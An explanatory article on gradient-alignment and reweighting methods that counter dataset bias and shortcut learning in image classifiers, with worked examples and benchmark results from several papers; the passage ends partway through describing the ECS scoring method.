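# Gradient-alignment methods for countering dataset bias during model training

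## Dataset bias, shortcuts and what a training gradient does

Dataset bias is a correlation in the training data between the label a model should predict and a property that does not define the class. In a collection of bird photographs, for instance, most waterbirds may appear over water and most landbirds over land. A classifier can then classify most of these photographs correctly by recognising the background, but it will fail on a duck in a forest. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which is right on most training examples for the wrong reason. Gradient-alignment methods change the parameter updates during training so that the many examples on which the shortcut works do not outweigh the few on which it fails.

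Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe research communities that work on this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of those names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. In one of the medical cases they collect, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals instead of the lungs.

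### Red zeros and green ones

Suppose a classifier has to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and in its training images most zeros are red and most ones are green. Shape defines the class, while colour is the bias attribute, which correlates with the label but doesn't define it. A red zero is a bias-aligned example because classifying it by colour gives the right label, and a green zero is bias-conflicting because classifying it by colour gives the wrong one.

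Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, defined these terms precisely. They call a dataset biased when an attribute other than the target nearly determines the label and a model could learn an unintended rule based on that attribute. An example is aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and conflicting if it does not. The conflict share is the fraction of training examples that are conflicting. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, use the symbol rho for the aligned fraction, while Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, use it for the conflicting fraction, so the same dataset appears as 99.5% in one paper and 0.5% in the other.

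A correlation in the training data does harm only when the correlated attribute is easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with a conflict share of 1% and tested them on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Networks trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. Networks trained to name the colour, with the digit as the bias, reached 99.97% against 100%. Colour displaced shape because it is easier to learn. The loss curves fit this explanation, since the loss on aligned examples fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on conflicting examples first rose and came down only later.

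### The test sets

Five image datasets recur in this literature.

| Test set | Label | Bias attribute | Conflict share in training | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit, 0 to 9 | colour | 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% | 60,000 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | object, ten classes | image corruption, such as fog | 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% | 50,000 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 5% | 4,795 |
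| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 1% in a class-balanced variant | 162,770 in the original |
| bFFHQ | young or old | gender | 1% or 0.5% | 19,200 |

Nam and colleagues built their Colored MNIST by pairing each of the ten digits with one of ten colours. An image that conflicts with this pairing gets one of the other nine colours. Their Corrupted CIFAR10 pairs each of ten classes of small object photographs with one of ten kinds of corruption, and has two versions with different sets of corruptions.

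Colored MNIST also has a two-class version, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label records whether the digit is below five, and every image is coloured red or green. The training data is split into two environments, subsets in which the colour rule holds to different degrees. In the construction described in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a model that classifies perfectly by shape can score only 75%. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of one training environment and 10% of the other, which makes colour the better predictor during training. It disagrees in 90% of the test environment.

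Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto oceans, lakes and forests from another. Its training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare (1,387 of the training images). Zhao and colleagues equalise the number of images per class in both datasets, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

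The faces in bFFHQ are mostly young women and old men. In *BiaSwap*, Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) built the dataset with 1% bias-conflicting images. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) used 0.5%. Both papers treat age as the label and gender as the bias, but Ahn and colleagues describe gender as the label and age as the bias.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same dataset. With a conflict share of 0.5% on the ten-colour MNIST, ordinary training reached 35.3% for Nam and colleagues, 32.7% for Kim and colleagues, 45.4% for Zhao and colleagues and 60.9% for Ahn and colleagues, who used convolutional networks and data augmentation. That spread is as large as many of the gains reported for debiasing methods, so comparing a method with the baseline in its own paper is more informative.

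### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training examples. When 95% of the examples are aligned, that average is a poor measure of performance on the other 5%. A classifier that uses only colour to tell zeros from ones would be 95% accurate on such data. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, and in that case testing doesn't reveal the problem.

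Two other measures reveal the shortcut. Unbiased accuracy is accuracy on test data in which the bias attribute is independent of the label. When no such data exists, as with CelebA, Nam and colleagues compute the accuracy for each combination of label and bias attribute and take the unweighted average. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these combinations. The colour-only classifier has an unbiased accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

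Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by empirical risk minimization (ERM) and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and 41.1%. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the *training* examples correctly in every group, including the rare ones. They had therefore fitted the examples that conflict with the bias, but did not generalize well to new ones.

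Unbiased accuracy can also overstate a model's performance when there are only two classes, because half of a balanced test set is then aligned. Kim and colleagues found that a plainly trained network scored 98.6% on aligned bFFHQ images and 51.0% on conflicting ones. Its unbiased accuracy is therefore about 75%, even though it is close to guessing wherever the shortcut fails. For this reason, Lee and colleagues score bFFHQ on conflicting images alone.

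### One step of ordinary training

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the cross-entropy loss on that example is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance against it. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. For every other class, the derivative is the probability the model gives that class. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to 2 − 2p, which Zhao and colleagues use to measure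 how much an example contributes to training. The residual, 1 − p, is near zero when the model is confidently right and near one when it is confidently wrong.

A model with two weights is enough to show how a shortcut wins. Take 100 coloured digits, 95 aligned and 5 conflicting, and code the classes as +1 and −1. Each image has two features:

- a core feature (shape), equal to the label, so of size 1;
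- a shortcut feature (colour), of size 2, whose sign matches the label in aligned images and opposes it in conflicting ones.

The larger feature represents the one that is easier to learn, since larger features produce larger gradients. The logistic classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability. Shape alone would classify all 100 images correctly.

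Both weights start at zero, so every probability is 0.5 and so is every residual. Each example pushes a weight by its residual times the feature, with the sign that makes the correct label more likely. On the core weight all 100 examples push the same way:

100 × 0.5 × 1 = 50

On the shortcut weight the conflicting examples push backwards:

95 × 0.5 × 2 − 5 × 0.5 × 2 = 95 − 5 = 90

ERM averages over the examples, which divides both numbers by 100 without changing their ratio. The first step therefore favours colour over shape by nearly two to one.

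With a step size of 0.01 on these sums, the weights become 0.5 and 0.9. The model now classifies an aligned image correctly with probability 0.91 and a conflicting one with probability 0.21. The loss on conflicting images has risen from 0.69 to 1.54, as in the curves of Nam and colleagues.

In so small a model the damage would not last. The aligned residuals have shrunk to 0.09 while the conflicting ones have grown to 0.79, and with only two weights the model cannot fit the five conflicting images unless shape comes to outweigh colour. A large network has another way out, which is to memorise them. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) demonstrates this on a linear task in which a constant factor enlarges the shortcut feature, and with it the gradients of the weights that use it. The trained model relied on the shortcut where it held and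 overfitted the leftover examples. Its final training loss was around one billionth, so unfinished training cannot be the explanation. (Reductions of this sort are common in the field. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) boils the two-class Colored MNIST down to two bits, one for digit and one for colour.)

### Reweighting and resampling

The standard remedies correct the imbalance in numbers. Static reweighting multiplies each group's loss by a weight fixed before training, usually the inverse of the group's frequency:

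weight of group g = total number of examples ÷ number of examples in g

For the digits this gives 100/95, or about 1.05, to aligned images and 100/5 = 20 to conflicting ones. Only the ratio matters. Zhao and colleagues leave the conflicting examples at weight 1 and give each aligned example the weight

number of conflicting examples ÷ (γ × number of aligned examples)

where γ is an adjustable constant. A larger γ tilts training towards the conflicting group. With γ = 1 the aligned weight is 5/95, or 1/19, and the first step changes as follows.

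| Group | Core push, ERM | Shortcut push, ERM | Core push, reweighted | Shortcut push, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 aligned | 47.5 | 95 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5 conflicting | 2.5 | −5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Sum | 50 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

The gradients on the shortcut weight cancel exactly, and the model first learns shape. This cancellation depends on equal residuals in the two groups, but in a real network the residuals soon diverge because the network quickly memorises the few conflicting examples.

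Resampling achieves the same balance by choosing which examples go into each batch, the set used for a single update. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) describes it as drawing examples so that each value of the bias attribute is equally frequent within every class. A batch of 100 digits would then hold about 50 aligned and 50 conflicting images, with a push of 50 on the core weight and 0 on the shortcut weight. In expectation, this is equivalent to reweighting up to a constant factor. Sagawa and colleagues implement their inverse-frequency weights by sampling every group with equal probability.

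Neither remedy creates new information. In that batch of 100, each of the five conflicting images appears ten times on average. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such repetition on Colored MNIST, using batches of 256. When half of each batch was conflicting but the images came from a dataset with a 1% conflict share, unbiased accuracy was 67.2%. When only 2 images per batch were conflicting but they came from the more varied pool in a dataset with a 5% share, it was 78.0%. On Corrupted CIFAR10 the gap was smaller, 33.1% against 36.7%. Drawing half of each batch from the more varied pool gave the best results on both datasets. Balancing batches therefore helps, but it does not make up for a lack of variety among the conflicting images. The same limit applies to any method that only changes how strongly existing examples influence training.

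### Two meanings of "aligning" gradients

One meaning is to make the groups' total contributions equal in size. At the first ERM step, the residuals add up to 47.5 for the aligned digits and 2.5 for the conflicting digits. Gradient Alignment, the method of Zhao and colleagues, balances these totals at every step using the current residuals, whereas static reweighting uses fixed counts.

Two other methods also work on size, but less directly. Ahn and colleagues train a biased auxiliary model to rely on the shortcut, then sample each example in proportion to the length of its gradient under that model, so that examples that conflict with the shortcut come up more often. Asaad and colleagues compute one gradient on a biased batch and one on a less biased batch, and extrapolate from the first past the second. In expectation, their update equals that of a batch with a third mix of groups, in which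 the rare group can have more than an equal share.

In the other sense, alignment means favouring parameter changes whose direction is the same across groups. At the first step, an aligned digit pushes the core weight, which responds to shape, by 0.5 and the colour weight by 1, while a conflicting digit pushes them by 0.5 and −1. A rule that compares the two groups' average pushes and keeps only the part they share would update the core weight alone, whether the conflicting group had five members or fifty. The AND-mask takes this approach by blocking the update of any parameter for which too few of the gradients share a sign. Fish, a gradient-matching method, also takes it, by rewarding a large inner product between gradients.

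These direction-based methods normally compare environments rather than aligned and conflicting groups. This choice matters in the red-and-green MNIST, where colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Both environments therefore push the colour weight in the same direction at the first step, so a test of sign alone would not filter out the shortcut.

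## Gradient Alignment: balancing the two groups at every step

Gradient Alignment (GA) rescales the loss on bias-aligned examples at every training step so that the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting groups contribute about equally to the gradient. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed GA as a replacement for static reweighting. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, and Zhao and colleagues extended it with further experiments in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm*.

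GA requires identifying which training examples conflict with the bias, using either bias labels or a biased auxiliary model, as the next section explains. Results with true bias labels come first because they show the effect of balancing most clearly.

### How hard one example pushes

Zhao and colleagues measure an example's contribution by the L1 norm of the gradient on the logits, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With the derivatives from the previous section, the correct class adds 1 − p. The probabilities of all classes sum to one, so the wrong classes together also add 1 − p, and

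contribution = (1 − p) + (1 − p) = 2 − 2p

This contribution is twice the residual. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the derivatives are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the contribution is 0.6.

This measure uses only the gradient with respect to the logits. By the chain rule, the gradient on a parameter also depends on how sensitive the logits are to that parameter, which GA ignores. This is harmless in the two-feature model because colour has the same size in every image, so equal residual totals produce equal and opposite gradients on the colour weight. In a deep network, the sensitivities may differ between the groups, in which case equal contributions only approximate equal parameter gradients. Ignoring the sensitivities makes GA faster, because the network already computes p.

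### The ratio and the rescaled loss

At each step GA adds up the residuals in the current batch, separately for the two groups, and forms the ratio

r = (sum of conflicting residuals) ÷ (γ × sum of aligned residuals)

The factor of two in each contribution cancels. GA then trains on the loss

r × (sum of aligned losses) + (sum of conflicting losses)

Here r is a plain number that multiplies every aligned gradient, so the aligned group's total contribution equals the conflicting group's total divided by γ. With γ = 1 the two groups contribute equally, and with γ = 1.6 the conflicting group contributes 1.6 times as much. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1.6 on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR10 and to 1.0 on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Colored MNIST, results changed little for values between 1 and 2.

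The extra computation is negligible. Each step still takes one forward and one backward pass, and the only addition is to sum two lists of residuals and divide.

All classes share a single ratio, because conflicting examples are too rare for every class to have one in each batch. If 0.5% of examples are conflicting, about 28% of random batches of 256 will contain none. The formula makes r zero for those batches, so they produce no gradient.

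For the 100 coloured digits of the previous section, the residuals at the first step add up to 47.5 for the aligned images and 2.5 for the conflicting ones. With γ = 1, this gives r = 2.5/47.5 = 1/19, the same weight as in static reweighting. The two methods differ only once the average residuals of the two groups begin to differ.

### Why fixed weights stop working

Zhao and colleagues tracked both groups' contributions while training on Colored MNIST. Under ordinary training, the aligned images dominated from the start, and the network quickly became biased. The gap narrowed later, but by then the network relied on colour and did not recover.

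Static reweighting began much better. The two groups' contributions were close in the early epochs, and unbiased accuracy rose quickly before slowly falling. The network had memorised the few conflicting images, so their residuals shrank and the aligned images came to contribute more, despite their small weight. Changing γ did not reverse the decline. GA kept the contributions balanced throughout, and accuracy stayed high.

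The two-feature model can reproduce this if each image also has some detail of its own, such as a stray pen mark, that lets the model memorise it. Suppose that after some training the residual is 0.2 on each of the 95 aligned images and 0.05 on each of the 5 conflicting ones. The aligned residuals then add up to 19 and the conflicting ones to 0.25. A fixed weight of 1/19 on the aligned images reduces their total to 1.0, which is still four times the conflicting total. GA lowers the weight to 0.25/19, or 1/76, which makes the two totals equal.

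| Method | Aligned weight | Aligned contribution | Conflicting contribution | Push on core weight | Push on shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 19 | 0.25 | 19.25 | 37.5 |
| Static reweighting | 1/19 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| GA | 1/76 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the first step, static reweighting pushed only on the core weight. Now it pushes harder on colour than on shape.

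Reweighting even speeds up the memorisation that undermines it. At the first step all residuals are equal, so a conflicting image pushes the weight on its own pen mark 19 times as hard as an aligned image does. GA doesn't prevent this, because conflicting images keep their full weight. But it reduces the aligned group's contribution as the conflicting residuals shrink, which removes the pull back towards colour.

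Other experiments also suggest that memorisation plays a role. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with and without random noise specific to each example. Without the noise, it learned the shortcut first, then switched to the core feature and generalised well. With the noise, it memorised the conflicting examples and kept the shortcut. In *Echoes*, Hu, Tu and Sang (2023) trained ordinary networks on real images for 30 epochs, using CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of car photographs with two biases. The error on the conflicting training images kept falling, and on CelebA it ended near zero.

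Those experiments used no group weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used them in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, and varied the size of the network. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. Their largest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. Extra weight on the conflicting images therefore helps only while the network is too small to memorise them.

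The decay also occurs when the weights apply to classes. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading over 500 epochs.

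Byrd and Lipton based their hypothesis on a theorem about linear classifiers. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, long training with cross-entropy moves its boundary towards the one with the widest margin. Only the positions of the training points determine that boundary, so weighting the points cannot change it. Deep networks usually separate their training data too, though the theorem does not cover them.

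Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why reweighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four digit classes, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common classes by step 40 but didn't separate the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, accuracy rose evenly across all four classes by step 70.

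In their simplified model of a network, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it appears in the table of training labels. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. For R = 10, it takes 216% longer. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their size reduces this delay to 13%, and keeps it below 42% for any R. Training converges to the same final outputs with or without these weights. The analysis concerns rare classes and uses squared loss, so it does not directly cover shortcuts, but it matches the early rise that Zhao and colleagues saw on Colored MNIST.

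### GA against reweighting with true bias labels

To compare methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues trained more than 700 models and gave every method the same network and training schedule on each dataset. They ran each setting three times.

| Dataset | Network | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected, three hidden layers of 100 units | 200 | 0.001 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, both versions | ResNet-20 | 200 | 0.001 |
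| Waterbirds and CelebA | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet photographs | 100 | 0.0001 |

A ResNet is a standard image network, and the number in its name is its layer count. All runs used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Zhao and colleagues recorded unbiased accuracy at the best and last epochs of each run. The next table shows both accuracies for GA and static reweighting with true bias labels. The conflict share is 2% for the first three datasets, 5% for Waterbirds and 1% for CelebA.

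| Dataset | Reweighting, best | Reweighting, last | GA, best | GA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 87.9 | 79.2 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first version | 48.9 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, second version | 53.1 | 47.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CelebA | 90.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 91.8 |

Most of GA's advantage comes from losing less accuracy after the best epoch. Its lead grows from 1.2 points at the best epoch to 9.4 at the last on Colored MNIST, and from 1.9 to 8.9 on Waterbirds. CelebA follows the same pattern. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR10, GA already has a little under half of its final lead at the best epoch. The first version is an exception, because GA's lead grows only from 4.0 to 4.6 points and its accuracy falls by about 3 points between the best epoch and the last.

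If memorisation causes the decay, it should get worse as conflicting examples become rarer, because a network can memorise a smaller set more easily. The last-epoch results on Colored MNIST fit this prediction.

| Conflict share | ERM | Reweighting | GA | GA's lead over reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.1 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 73.5 | 79.2 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 59.5 | 65.5 | 84.4 | 18.9 |
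| 0.5% | 43.2 | 51.8 | 77.7 | 25.9 |

By the last epoch, reweighting is at most 9 points above ordinary training. The trend is weaker on Corrupted CIFAR10. In the second version, GA's lead grows from 6.2 to 9.9 points as the share falls from 5% to 0.5%, but in the first version it peaks at 7.1 points, at a share of 1%.

The value of this stability depends on whether one can stop training at the right time. Finding the best epoch requires measuring unbiased accuracy on data in which the shortcut often fails. Ordinary validation data have the same bias as the training set, so the model tends to score higher on them at epochs when it uses the shortcut. Hu and colleagues make the same objection to early stopping. Zhao and colleagues report the best epoch because earlier papers did, but they consider some of the resulting scores too optimistic.

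Someone with true bias labels can do better by setting aside some conflicting examples and stopping when accuracy on those begins to fall. For that person, the best-epoch columns are a fairer guide, and GA's benefit there is mostly between one and four points. However, conflicting examples are scarce, and setting some aside leaves fewer for training.

Another remedy is regularisation, which penalises large parameter values or otherwise limits how closely a network fits its training data. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the effect of importance weights. Sagawa and colleagues found in their 2020 experiments that stronger regularisation reduced the worst-group error of large networks but increased their average error. A reweighted network with a well-chosen penalty might therefore perform better at the last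 epoch than the one Zhao and colleagues trained. But the strength of the penalty must also be tuned, and tuning it well again requires data in which the shortcut fails.

### Comparison with other methods

Without bias labels, GA depends on estimates of which examples conflict. Zhao and colleagues gave the same estimates to static reweighting and product-of-experts. They also ran two methods that find conflicting examples in their own way: Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure, and Lee and colleagues' feature augmentation method, which builds on Learning from Failure by mixing features from different images.

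Learning from Failure trains a biased model alongside the main one and weights each example by

biased model's loss ÷ (biased model's loss + main model's loss)

An example that is hard for the biased model gets a weight near one. The weights change during training, as in GA, but each depends only on how the two models perform on that example. Nothing keeps the two groups' totals equal, which Zhao and colleagues see as the main reason GA does better.

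Product-of-experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a biased model during training and computes the loss on the normalised product. When the biased model is confidently right about an example, the product is right too, so the main model learns little from that example.

Each cell below gives unbiased accuracy at the best epoch and then at the last. The conflict share on Colored MNIST is 2%.

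| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.6 / 73.5 | 77.1 / 75.7 | 77.4 / 71.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 86.7 / 75.1 | 80.4 / 76.9 | 84.4 / 61.0 |
| Feature augmentation | 86.9 / 81.2 | 79.5 / 74.5 | 84.3 / 73.2 |
| Product-of-experts | 75.4 / 75.0 | 85.8 / 83.2 | 81.1 / 74.5 |
| Static reweighting, estimated groups | 88.6 / 79.6 | 82.7 / 77.2 | 88.3 / 80.5 |
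| GA, estimated groups | 89.5 / 88.9 | 86.1 / 85.5 | 89.5 / 87.4 |

On CelebA, Learning from Failure starts well but loses 23 points and ends 10 points below ordinary training. Static reweighting beats Learning from Failure and feature augmentation at the best epoch on all three datasets. That is a good reason to include it as a baseline, though Zhao and colleagues point out that some papers leave it out.

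Product-of-experts does better than GA in a few of the hardest Corrupted CIFAR10 settings.

| Version and conflict share | Product-of-experts, best | Product-of-experts, last | GA, best | GA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1% | 45.6 | 40.4 | 42.6 | 40.9 |
| First, 0.5% | 42.7 | 39.4 | 35.0 | 34.3 |
| Second, 0.5% | 42.4 | 39.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 |

By the last epoch, Gradient Alignment still leads only on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting data, by about five points. Its results vary a lot elsewhere. On Colored MNIST with the same share, its best score is only 50.0%. On the second version of Corrupted CIFAR10, its best score is higher with 0.5% conflicting data than with 1% (42.4% against 36.8%), although less conflicting data should make the task harder.

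High accuracy on aligned images can be a sign of bias. In the second version of Corrupted CIFAR10, an ordinary network trained with a 1% conflict share classified 99.6% of the aligned test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for the same kind of network trained on unbiased data. The first network was recognising the corruption, which is easier than recognising the object. A debiased model should therefore lose some accuracy on aligned images, and such a drop does not count against GA.

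Zhao and colleagues also measured how far predictions depend on the bias attribute, using two scores for which 1 is ideal. Demographic parity is one minus the difference in how often the model predicts a given class for the two values of the attribute. Equalised odds makes the same comparison within each true class and averages the results. On Waterbirds, GA with estimated groups scored 0.99 on both, so its predictions hardly depended on the background. Static reweighting scored 0.61 and 0.60, close to the 0.57 that ordinary training scored on both. On CelebA, GA had the best equalised odds (0.91, against 0.76 for Learning from Failure), but Learning from Failure had better demographic parity (0.80 against 0.73).

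### Very few conflicting examples

GA needs some conflicting examples, because without them r is always zero. Zhao and colleagues tested how few it can work with by reducing the number of conflicting images in Colored MNIST to 180, 60 and 30.

| Conflicting images | Conflict share | ERM | Reweighting | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.3% | 32.8 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 18.3 | 27.3 | 60.0 |
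| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1 | 22.9 | 53.9 |

With 30 conflicting images, about three per digit, GA still classifies more than half of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Reweighting scores only 9 points higher than ordinary training.

These scores are probably from the best epoch, because reweighting reaches 56.0% here with 180 conflicting images but reached only 51.8% at the last epoch with 300. If they are, stability alone cannot explain GA's lead in this test, because GA also reaches a much higher peak. A network may memorise 60 images before it has learned much about shape, and fixed weights would then lose their balance before the good early phase has begun.

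With 30 conflicting images among 60,000, about 88% of random batches of 256 contain none, so the formula gives r = 0 for those batches. GA then learns almost entirely from the remaining 12%, whereas static reweighting still trains on the aligned images in every batch, with a tiny weight.

The lack of variety still lowers accuracy, as it did with balanced batches. GA reached 89.1% with 1,200 conflicting images, about 35 points more than with 30.

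### The order of training

GA balances the groups from the first step. One could instead train on one group first and balance later, as in curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this alternative on Colored MNIST with a 2% conflict share, splitting the 200 epochs in half.

| Epochs 1 to 100 | Epochs 101 to 200 | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | ERM | 73.6 |
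| aligned images only | GA | 80.9 |
| conflicting images only | GA | 87.5 |
| GA | GA | 89.1 |

Starting with the aligned images lowers performance by 8.2 points, even though 100 epochs of GA follow. The shortcut is evidently hard to unlearn, as the contribution curves for ordinary training also suggest. Starting with the conflicting images lowers performance by only 1.6 points. The usual colour of a digit is never right in those images, so the network cannot learn the shortcut during the first half of training.

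### Adding a self-supervised task

GA reweights the aligned images, and when r is small it makes little use of them, even though they make up nearly all of the data and their shapes are as informative as those of the conflicting images. The extended paper tries to recover some of this information with self-supervised tasks, which train a network on targets computed from the images themselves, without labels.

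On Corrupted CIFAR10, Zhao and colleagues added rotation prediction, in which the network receives each image rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and predicts the angle. On Waterbirds, they used dense contrastive learning, which takes two random crops of the same photograph and trains the network to make the features of matching regions similar to each other and different from those of other regions. They found dense contrastive learning unsuitable for very small images. Both tasks slow training but add no computation when the finished model is used.

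The table gives last-epoch accuracy, with true bias labels for GA.

| Dataset and conflict share | ERM | ERM with added task | GA | GA with added task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first version, 5% | 42.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 63.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first version, 0.5% | 15.6 | 23.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, second version, 5% | 39.3 | 47.9 | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, second version, 0.5% | 14.2 | 20.2 | 42.6 | 50.6 |
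| Waterbirds, 5% | 75.7 | 80.8 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

The added task helps GA most when conflicting images are rarest. In the first version of Corrupted CIFAR10, it raises GA's score by 12.8 points when conflicting images make up 0.5% of the data and by 4.5 points when they make up 5%. This makes sense if GA is limited mainly by the small variety of conflicting images in these settings, since the task lets the network learn general features from the aligned ones. The balancing is still needed, because ordinary training with the added task scores below GA alone in every row.

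With estimated groups, adding the self-supervised task raises GA from 34.3% to 44.5% in the first version at a 0.5% share. This is the one setting where product-of-experts still led at the last epoch. GA now exceeds its 39.4%, although product-of-experts was trained without a self-supervised task.

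## Finding the bias-conflicting examples when none are labelled

GA requires a group label for each training example, but in most real datasets the bias attribute is unlabelled and often unknown. The usual substitute for labels is a biased auxiliary model. If a model classifies purely by the shortcut, the examples it gets wrong are by definition the bias-conflicting ones, so an example's residual under that model can be used to score how likely it is to conflict with the bias. Keeping the auxiliary model biased is hard, because a network trained for long enough also memorises the conflicting examples.

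### Why the signal appears and then fades

In the two-feature model of coloured digits, one training step already separates the groups: the residual falls to 0.09 on aligned images and rises to 0.79 on conflicting ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a more general version for very wide networks, whose training resembles that of a linear model. Their condition is

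shortcut strength × (1 − 2 × conflict share) > core strength

When the condition holds, the loss computed from the model's expected output is, for an initial period, below log 2 (about 0.69) on every aligned example and above log 2 on every conflicting one. A two-class model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of log 2. Fazla and Hashemi leave "strength" undefined, but in the two-feature model it corresponds to the square of a feature's size. The condition is then 4 × 0.9 > 1, and it would hold for any conflict share below 37.5%.

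The theorem does not establish how long this period lasts. To measure how much of the signal remains in an ordinary trained network, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by residual. At a given threshold, precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are conflicting, and recall is the fraction of conflicting examples that are flagged. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds, and for a random ranking it is about equal to the conflict share. The network's ranking had an average precision of 27.0% on Colored MNIST with a 2% conflict share and 13.3% on CelebA with a 1% share. Both are better than chance, but memorisation has clearly destroyed much of the signal.

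One remedy is to stop training early. Just Train Twice, a 2021 method, trains a network briefly and flags the examples it misclassifies. This works only with a good stopping point, which is again hard to choose without bias labels.

Another remedy is to change the auxiliary model's loss. Generalised cross-entropy, which Learning from Failure uses for its biased model, is

(1 − p^α) ÷ α

where p is the probability of the correct label and α is a constant between 0 and 1. As α approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^α, so an example has less influence the worse the model does on it. With the usual α of 0.7, an aligned digit at p = 0.91 keeps 94% of its push and a conflicting one at p = 0.21 keeps 34%. If p on a conflicting digit falls to 0.01, only 4% is left. The loss therefore favours examples that the shortcut already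 explains, and it slows the memorisation of the others without stopping it.

### Effective bias-Conflicting Scoring

Zhao and colleagues pair GA with Effective bias-Conflicting Scoring (ECS), which trains two auxiliary models with the same architecture but different random starting points. A model counts as confident about an example if it gives the correct label a probability above a threshold η. How ECS treats each example in a batch depends on both models.

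| First model | Second model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| confident | confident | both models train on the example as usual |
| confident | not confident | the first model moves to increase its loss on the example |
| not confident | confident | the second model moves to increase its loss on the example |
| not confident | not confident | neither model uses the example |

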